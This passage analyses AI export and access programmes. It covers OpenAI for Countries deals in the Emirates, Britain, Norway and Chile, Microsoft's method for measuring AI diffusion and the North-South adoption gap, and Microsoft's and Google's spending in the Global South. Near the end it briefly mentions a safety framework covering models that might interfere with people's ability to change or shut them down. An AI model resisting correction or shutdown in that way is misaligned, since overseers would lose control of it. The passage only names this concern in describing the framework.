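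War has since changed the plan. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that officials now want to spread most of the campus across several sites, put some of it underground and add air defences. The first phase should go ahead with extra protection. In late October the first 200 megawatts were still due before the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

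If that happens, the Emirates will have received more computing power through the programme than any of the other three countries examined here. They also gave the most in return, by investing in the United States and agreeing to cut their AI ties with China.

G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project. The project is hard to reconcile with "democratic AI", because the Emirates are a federation of hereditary monarchies that bans political parties. One of OpenAI's own tests is whether a government can use AI to amass control, and Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42.

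OpenAI can reply that "democratic" describes the technology, not the customer. Emiratis get the same kind of tool as Americans, OpenAI decides who has access to its models, and the alternative might have been a Chinese system with none of these protections. G42 also signed the Seoul commitments and has its own safety framework. These are real advantages, and the break with China is a strategic gain for the United States. But they are arguments for American AI, and they would be just as strong if the Emirates used it to watch dissidents. OpenAI's announcement described no way to detect or stop that.

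ITIF, a think tank that favours such exports, advised the US government in *Comments to International Trade Administration Regarding the American AI Exports Program* (2025) to emphasise economic and security benefits instead of values when promoting American AI abroad. That would be more honest than an appeal to values, at least in the case of the Emirates.

The relationship is also becoming closer. In November 2026 OpenAI signed several more agreements in Abu Dhabi, and funds in the region were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. A company is less free to object to a government's conduct when that government is its host, customer and possibly investor.

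### Britain and Norway

The two European projects fit OpenAI's description of democratic AI much better, but OpenAI did not go through with either as announced.

In September 2025, OpenAI promised in *Introducing Stargate UK* to provide computing power in the UK for uses where location matters, such as public services, finance and national security. It said it would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI models, in early 2026, and possibly 31,000 later. This meant it would consider buying capacity built by the British company Nscale. In April 2026, OpenAI paused the project and blamed energy costs and regulation. It told ITPro, in *OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project*, that it would go ahead under the right conditions. It was still planning a large research hub in London and helping the government use AI in public services.

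By September, Osborne was telling Canadians that their country had the energy and land for OpenAI's data centres (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had not broken a promise to Britain, because it had only agreed to explore the project there. The British government had nonetheless made the project part of its plans for the North East of England.

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* described a bigger project, a site near Narvik with 230 megawatts of capacity and a target of 100,000 Nvidia GPUs by the end of 2026. Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker would own it equally, and OpenAI would be one of the first customers. The owners would give Norwegian start-ups and researchers priority access.

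In April 2026 Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 more chips at the Stargate Norway site, on top of an earlier $6.2 billion commitment. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's talks with Nscale for the capacity had ended without an agreement. Three months earlier, OpenAI's overhang report had listed Stargate Norway among the company's established partnerships and called it its first European infrastructure deployment. The report's count of eleven countries therefore included at least one where the main project depended on an unfinished negotiation.

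Norway still fared rather well, because the Norwegian and British companies that owned the site could find another tenant when OpenAI did not sign. A country that wants computing power to outlast a partnership should care more about who owns the site than about which company is announced as a partner.

### Chile and the American export programme

On 17 November 2026 OpenAI announced a memorandum of understanding with Chile's science ministry, a signed statement of intent that usually creates no binding obligations. The Chilean newspaper El Mercurio saw the three-page text and described it in Grupo de Diarios América's *Así es el acuerdo entre OpenAI y el MinCiencia que firmó Lincolao* (2026). The memorandum covers training for civil servants, support for start-ups, and the possible use in government of tools such as ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. It contains no commitment to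 invest, to buy a minimum amount or to build infrastructure in Chile. OpenAI's representatives will join monthly working groups with the ministry.

The lack of obligations also protects Chile, which has not promised to buy anything. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* that the two sides will decide later what each will provide. The main dispute is about data. Gael Yeomans, an opposition member of Congress, asked whether OpenAI would have access to Chileans' data and for what purpose. The memorandum leaves that to future contracts. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a prominent computer scientist, asked whether Chile wanted to depend on a company with "so little ethics". Supporters replied that trained officials and simpler paperwork would help ordinary people, and one congressman compared the state today to a pedal-powered tank.

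Chile has its own alternative, Latam-GPT, an open-source model trained on Latin American data that its national AI centre launched in February 2026. "We're at the table — we're not on the menu," said Gabriel Boric, then the president, according to Dawn's *Chile launches Latam-GPT*.

OpenAI credits the American SI Exports Program with supporting the Chilean deal and describes itself as one of the programme's anchor partners. "SI" stands for super intelligence; the U.S. Department of Commerce changed the name from the American AI Exports Program. According to DLA Piper's *Department of Commerce seeks AI technology packages for export promotion* (2026), companies form consortia that offer a complete package, from chips to applications, and each consortium names one anchor member. On its programme page, the department also calls the standing consortia the "menu" that American officials will offer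 to foreign buyers.

By July 2026 companies had submitted 78 applications. Successful applicants may get help from American diplomats, access to federal financing and faster export licences, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). This could make access cheaper and quicker for a buyer. But the official recommending OpenAI's products works for a government whose stated aim is to win globally in AI, and whose licences decide what the buyer can have.

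### Customers or capacity

Critics can therefore say that OpenAI for Countries builds up OpenAI's customer base more than its partners' capacity. OpenAI has an obvious reason to do so. Axios noted at the launch that expansion abroad would be key to making the company's huge investments pay off. *OpenAI en Chile* (2026), an opinion column in El Mostrador, argues that the danger lies less in using OpenAI's tools than in a hurried modernisation that gives one corporation too much influence over public priorities.

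OpenAI replies that it offers training as well as subscriptions, and that each government chooses what it wants. In December 2026 Osborne told the Gitex technology summit in Dubai that governments, not Sam Altman, are in charge of AI ambitions, Cabral reported in *Gitex 2026* (2026). Some of the record supports him. Estonia has ChatGPT in every secondary school, and more than 60% of its teachers use it weekly. In Australia OpenAI plans to work with employers to train more than 1.5 million workers. OpenAI made its firmest promise to Singapore, where it will put more than S$300 million into an applied AI laboratory, training and wider access, according to *OpenAI launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore*, a release from the country's digital ministry (MDDI).

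A fair way to judge between OpenAI and its critics is to ask what a country would keep if OpenAI left. Norway kept the data centre when OpenAI left. Singapore would keep people with experience of building AI products. Estonian teachers would keep some general skills but would need another chatbot. Chile would so far keep very little. The critics are right about Chile and only partly right about Singapore. The difference comes mostly from money and bargaining power, which the poorest countries have least of.

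Chile can still improve its position, because the most important contracts have not been written yet. It could insist that its data stay under Chilean control, that officials also learn to use competing systems, and that ministries be able to move their work to another supplier, or to Latam-GPT where it is good enough.

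## Microsoft and Google on closing the adoption gap

OpenAI's partner countries are mostly rich. Microsoft and Google, which signed the Seoul commitments, have focused more of their public advocacy on Africa and South Asia. Microsoft argues that unequal use of AI is a serious harm in itself.

In *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide*, released during the New Delhi summit, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, compare AI with electricity. More than a century of unequal access to electricity widened the economic gap between North and South. AI is useful in almost every industry, so late adopters face a small disadvantage in each, and the disadvantages add up. But Smith and Crampton think AI may also be the South's biggest chance this century to catch up, if its young and growing population uses the technology well.

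UN bodies, which do not sell cloud services, share this concern. In July 2026, a United Nations panel warned that the rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality (Irish Examiner, *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns*, 2026). The UN's development agency had already called for cooperation so that AI becomes "a shared public good rather than a concentrated advantage", KQ2 reported.

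The comparison with electricity assumes that people who use AI gain much from it. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* finds that countries differ sharply in how well they turn access into productivity, jobs and better public services. Low use is therefore harmful mainly where people would benefit from AI but can't get it, and user counts don't distinguish those people from people who tried a chatbot and found it useless.

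### How Microsoft counts users

Microsoft defines AI diffusion as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. Nobody has a list of these people. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, estimate their number from the anonymised usage data that Windows computers send to Microsoft:

1. They take Windows users with at least 90 minutes of activity in a month and work out what share of them visited any of 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek.
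2. Where unusually few users agree to share data, as in parts of Europe, they blend the country's figure with the global average. A country with half the average sharing rate gets a figure that is half its own and half the world's.
3. They multiply by an estimate of how many working-age people have a PC or tablet. This factor never falls below 10%, however few devices a country has.
4. They add phone users by assuming that AI use on phones, relative to desktops, matches the country's general web traffic. Then they subtract an estimate of the people who use both.

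The last step can more than double the estimate. Suppose 8% of a country's working-age people use AI on a desktop, and its mobile traffic is one and a half times its desktop traffic. The method assumes that 12% use AI on a phone, subtracts 1 percentage point for people who use both, and arrives at 19%. More than half of that figure comes from an assumption that Misra and colleagues admit is difficult to validate, and the assumption matters most where people go online mainly by phone.

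There are other blind spots. A computer that a whole class shares may look like one user. Someone who uses only an AI assistant inside a phone's messaging app never appears in the Windows data. The measure also ignores depth, so a person who asks for a recipe counts the same as one who runs a business with AI. (OpenAI's capability overhang report has the opposite problem, since it measures depth but only among paying customers.)

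The figures are also coarse in Africa. In the 2025 country table, Nigeria and Ghana have the same share, 8.71%, because Microsoft had too little data on either and gave both a regional average. Nobody could use that table to tell whether a training programme in Accra had made a difference.

The true gap could be larger than the published one, because some of these problems make it look smaller. Blending probably pulls the figures for high-use European countries down towards the world average, and the 10% minimum raises the figures for the countries with the fewest devices.

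Misra and colleagues compared their results with outside data. Google searches for "ChatGPT" were unusually common in Sri Lanka, Peru, Nepal, Pakistan and Panama, which fits their finding of strong interest in many developing countries. A World Bank ranking based on ChatGPT traffic matched theirs for Singapore, the United States and Canada but put Brunei and Suriname near the top, perhaps because a few heavy users can distort the numbers in a small country. These comparisons make the broad ranking believable, but confirming that a country's share is 12% and not 16% would take household surveys with the same question in every country.

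### Whether the gap is widening

Microsoft groups countries into a richer, industrialised North and a developing South. The first three rows below come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Microsoft published the second-quarter figures on 21 September, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). A Thai news report from RYT9 (2026) and a Chinese one, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), give the same regional shares.

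| Period | North | South | Gap in points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap between Northern and Southern adoption has grown in every period in percentage points, but the ratio between them has hardly changed. In May, Microsoft wrote that Northern adoption was growing more than twice as fast as Southern adoption. This is true in percentage points (2.8 against 1.3), but relative to its starting level, adoption grew by 11% in the North and 9% in the South. In the following quarter, it grew by about 5% in both.

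The gap in points reflects how many people are missing out, and that number is rising. Measured by the ratio, the South is so far falling behind only slightly, if at all. When two groups start from different levels and grow at the same rate, the gap in points widens until the leader slows down, so the widening alone is weak evidence of a growing injustice.

At the past year's pace of about three points, the South would need roughly two more years to reach the North's early 2025 level of adoption.

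### What keeps people from using AI

Misra and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.83) between countries' rankings by GDP per person and by AI use. But poorer countries don't always use AI much less. In early 2025, Jordan had almost the same share of users as Germany (25.4% against 26.5%), with less than a tenth of the income per person.

In its May report, Microsoft attributes the adoption gap to differences in electricity, internet access and digital skills. About 98% of people in the Global North have electricity, compared with 89% in the Global South. The differences are much larger for internet access (90% compared with 66%) and basic digital skills (70% compared with 48%).

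Misra and colleagues examined the 15 countries with the lowest internet access for which they had enough data. In these countries, 9% of working-age people used AI, compared with 17% across the broader set of countries. Among people who were online, however, 23% used AI, compared with 20% elsewhere. In Pakistan, 10% of people used AI overall, but 33% of those online did. Misra and colleagues concluded that demand already exists in these countries and that the main barrier is lack of access.

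That is good evidence of demand, but the people who get online first in a poor country tend to be richer and better educated than their neighbours. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that people who connect later may have weaker digital skills and adopt AI more slowly.

For the South as a whole, internet access seems to explain only about half the gap. Microsoft's first-quarter figures imply that around 23% of Southerners who are online use AI, compared with 31% of Northerners. If the South had the North's internet access and nothing else changed, its share would rise from 15% to about 21%, still six points below the North's. This is a rough calculation, because the AI figures cover working-age people and the internet figures cover everyone.

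Language probably accounts for some of the remaining gap. In South Korea, AI use rose from 26% in early 2025 to 41% a year later. OpenAI's free model scored 16 on the Korean university entrance exam in the GPT-3.5 era, while GPT-5 scored 100. Microsoft attributes the rise in use to better Korean, government policy and a craze for AI images in the style of Studio Ghibli, but nobody has separated the effects of the three. Microsoft gives a similar explanation for Japan. Both countries belong to the Global North, so better local-language AI has so far helped to widen the gap that Microsoft hopes it will close. Speakers of Hausa or Chichewa will need the same improvement, but models have far less text in those languages to learn from.

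Price also affects adoption. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, offers a free chatbot and lets anyone download its model. Microsoft estimated that DeepSeek's use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions, helped by promotion through partners such as Huawei.

The World Bank's list of barriers also includes data, management and institutions, which no company can simply install. New America's *Closing the Adoption Gap* (2026) also looks beyond technical capability to explain what helps and hinders adoption in the South. A country can have plenty of data centres and still have many people who see no reason to use AI. The United States, for example, leads the world in frontier models and AI infrastructure, yet it ranked 21st in use in the second quarter, at 33%.

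### Microsoft's $50 billion

In New Delhi Microsoft announced that it was "on pace" to invest $50 billion by 2030 to bring AI to the Global South. Smith and Crampton reported that in its last financial year the company had spent more than $8 billion on data centres serving the South and more than $2 billion on technology and skills programmes. Five years at that rate comes to $50 billion. Together with the phrase "on pace", this makes the announcement look more like a forecast that current spending will continue than a promise of new money.

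Microsoft spent about four-fifths of the past year's total on data centres, which it uses to sell cloud services. The other $2 billion included grants, training, donated technology and discounts on Microsoft's own products. The donations and discounts can be very useful to a school, but they cost Microsoft less than list prices suggest.

Microsoft has delivered most visibly on internet access. It set out to bring access to 250 million people in underserved communities, including 100 million in Africa. By November 2025 it counted 117 million in Africa, and a week after the New Delhi announcement it published a post headed "Celebrating 250 million". This part of the programme favours Microsoft least, because newly connected people can use competing products such as DeepSeek.

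Microsoft gave skills training to 5.6 million people in India in 2025 and aims for 20 million by 2030. It also plans to support two million Indian teachers. These figures count participants but don't measure whether they learned something they use.

Crampton's view of sovereign AI fits this programme. In July she argued that AI sovereignty "doesn't mean doing it alone", according to Euronews' *How Microsoft believes AI sovereignty can bridge the global divide* (2026). Microsoft offers governments extra controls in its public cloud, private versions of the cloud for sensitive work, and partnerships with national companies. It promises that customers keep control of what they build. Smith and Crampton add that the Global South could hardly pay for all the infrastructure it needs without foreign investment.

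They are probably right about the money, and few countries could build everything themselves. Norway shows that foreign demand can coexist with local ownership, since Microsoft now rents capacity at a site it doesn't own. But the choices Crampton describes are mostly different ways of buying from Microsoft. A finance ministry should also ask how much it would cost to leave, and who can order Microsoft to switch the service off.

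### Google's money in Africa

Google's best-known programme is much smaller. In July 2025 it announced $37 million for AI in Africa. Of this, $25 million supports work on food security, such as early warning of hunger and crops that withstand bad weather. Another $3 million goes to Masakhane, a network of African researchers who build language technology. The remaining $9 million covers the rest of the package, including university grants. Google also opened an AI community centre in Accra.

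The $37 million includes earlier commitments, so adding it to Google's previous announcements would count some of the money twice.

Still, the money is well targeted. Masakhane's African Languages Hub also leads LINGUA Africa, a $5.5 million fund for language data that Microsoft supports with the Gates Foundation and the British government. Rival companies are therefore funding some of the same groundwork, led by African researchers. In February 2026 Google released WAXAL, an open collection of speech in 21 African languages, gathered with partners including Makerere University in Uganda and the University of Ghana. African start-ups can train speech models on it without becoming Google customers.

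Google's largest commitments, like Microsoft's, are to data centres. In October 2025 it promised $15 billion over five years for an AI hub in Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promoted the project again in New Delhi. The $15 billion is about 400 times the African total. This comparison shows where Google expects customers, though it is a little unfair because data centres cost much more than grants for researchers.

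### Safety in the access programmes

The safety work in Microsoft's programme is mainly testing in more languages. The company is helping to extend AILuminate, a safety benchmark, with 7,000 prompts written for Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Japanese and Korean. Local partners help to write the prompts from scratch, because a translated test can miss an insult or a threat that makes sense only in the local language. The work is useful, and it is the kind of evaluation that companies promised in New Delhi. But the pilot includes no African language, although Microsoft describes Africa as one of the places where the need is greatest.

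None of the programme's five parts deals with severe risk. Microsoft covers that elsewhere, most recently in a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, published in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires a model to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than get round the rules to complete it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and expects a revised version to guide development from 2027. Until then, a customer in Nairobi can use the draft to learn what Microsoft intends, but can learn little from it about how current products behave.

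Google's nearest equivalent is the Frontier Safety Framework of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Since September 2025 it has covered models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, change or shut them down. Microsoft's draft describes how a model should behave, while Google's framework sets out which dangerous abilities to look for in a model and what to do if it has them. A country importing AI would want both kinds of document from each company.

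Microsoft has acknowledged that access and safety can conflict, at least in the case of its competitor DeepSeek. In its January report, Microsoft welcomed DeepSeek for lowering barriers for millions of people but warned that open models can spread widely "with limited oversight".

### Whether the diagnosis serves the sellers

If the problem is too little AI use, the solution is to use more AI, which Microsoft and Google sell. Smith openly described the commercial logic in New Delhi, saying "We need to generate demand that will unleash more capital" for infrastructure, according to New Kerala's *Microsoft Urges Action to Close Widening AI Divide Between Global North and South*. A government that accepts this reasoning may create customers for data centres before it knows what its citizens need.

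Microsoft has a fair defence. It publishes its method and data, its measure counts people who use rival products, and the UN and the World Bank also see a serious divide. The objection is much stronger against the remedy. The World Bank thinks developing countries can gain most from "small AI", affordable tools for particular tasks that are adapted to local languages and needs. A crop-disease detector that runs on a cheap phone could be worth more to a farmer than a subscription to a frontier model, but it would earn a cloud company much less.

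Evidence of benefits to users is still limited. One of Microsoft's best examples comes from Punjab, where 150,000 farmers adopted water-saving methods. The farmers changed because groundwater was running out, and Microsoft's AI lets officials track the change from satellite images. This tracking helps a government direct its efforts but does not show that AI saved the water. Before a ministry signs up for more, it could ask for a trial that compares villages or schools using the tool with similar ones that don't, and measures harvests or reading scores instead of log-ins.
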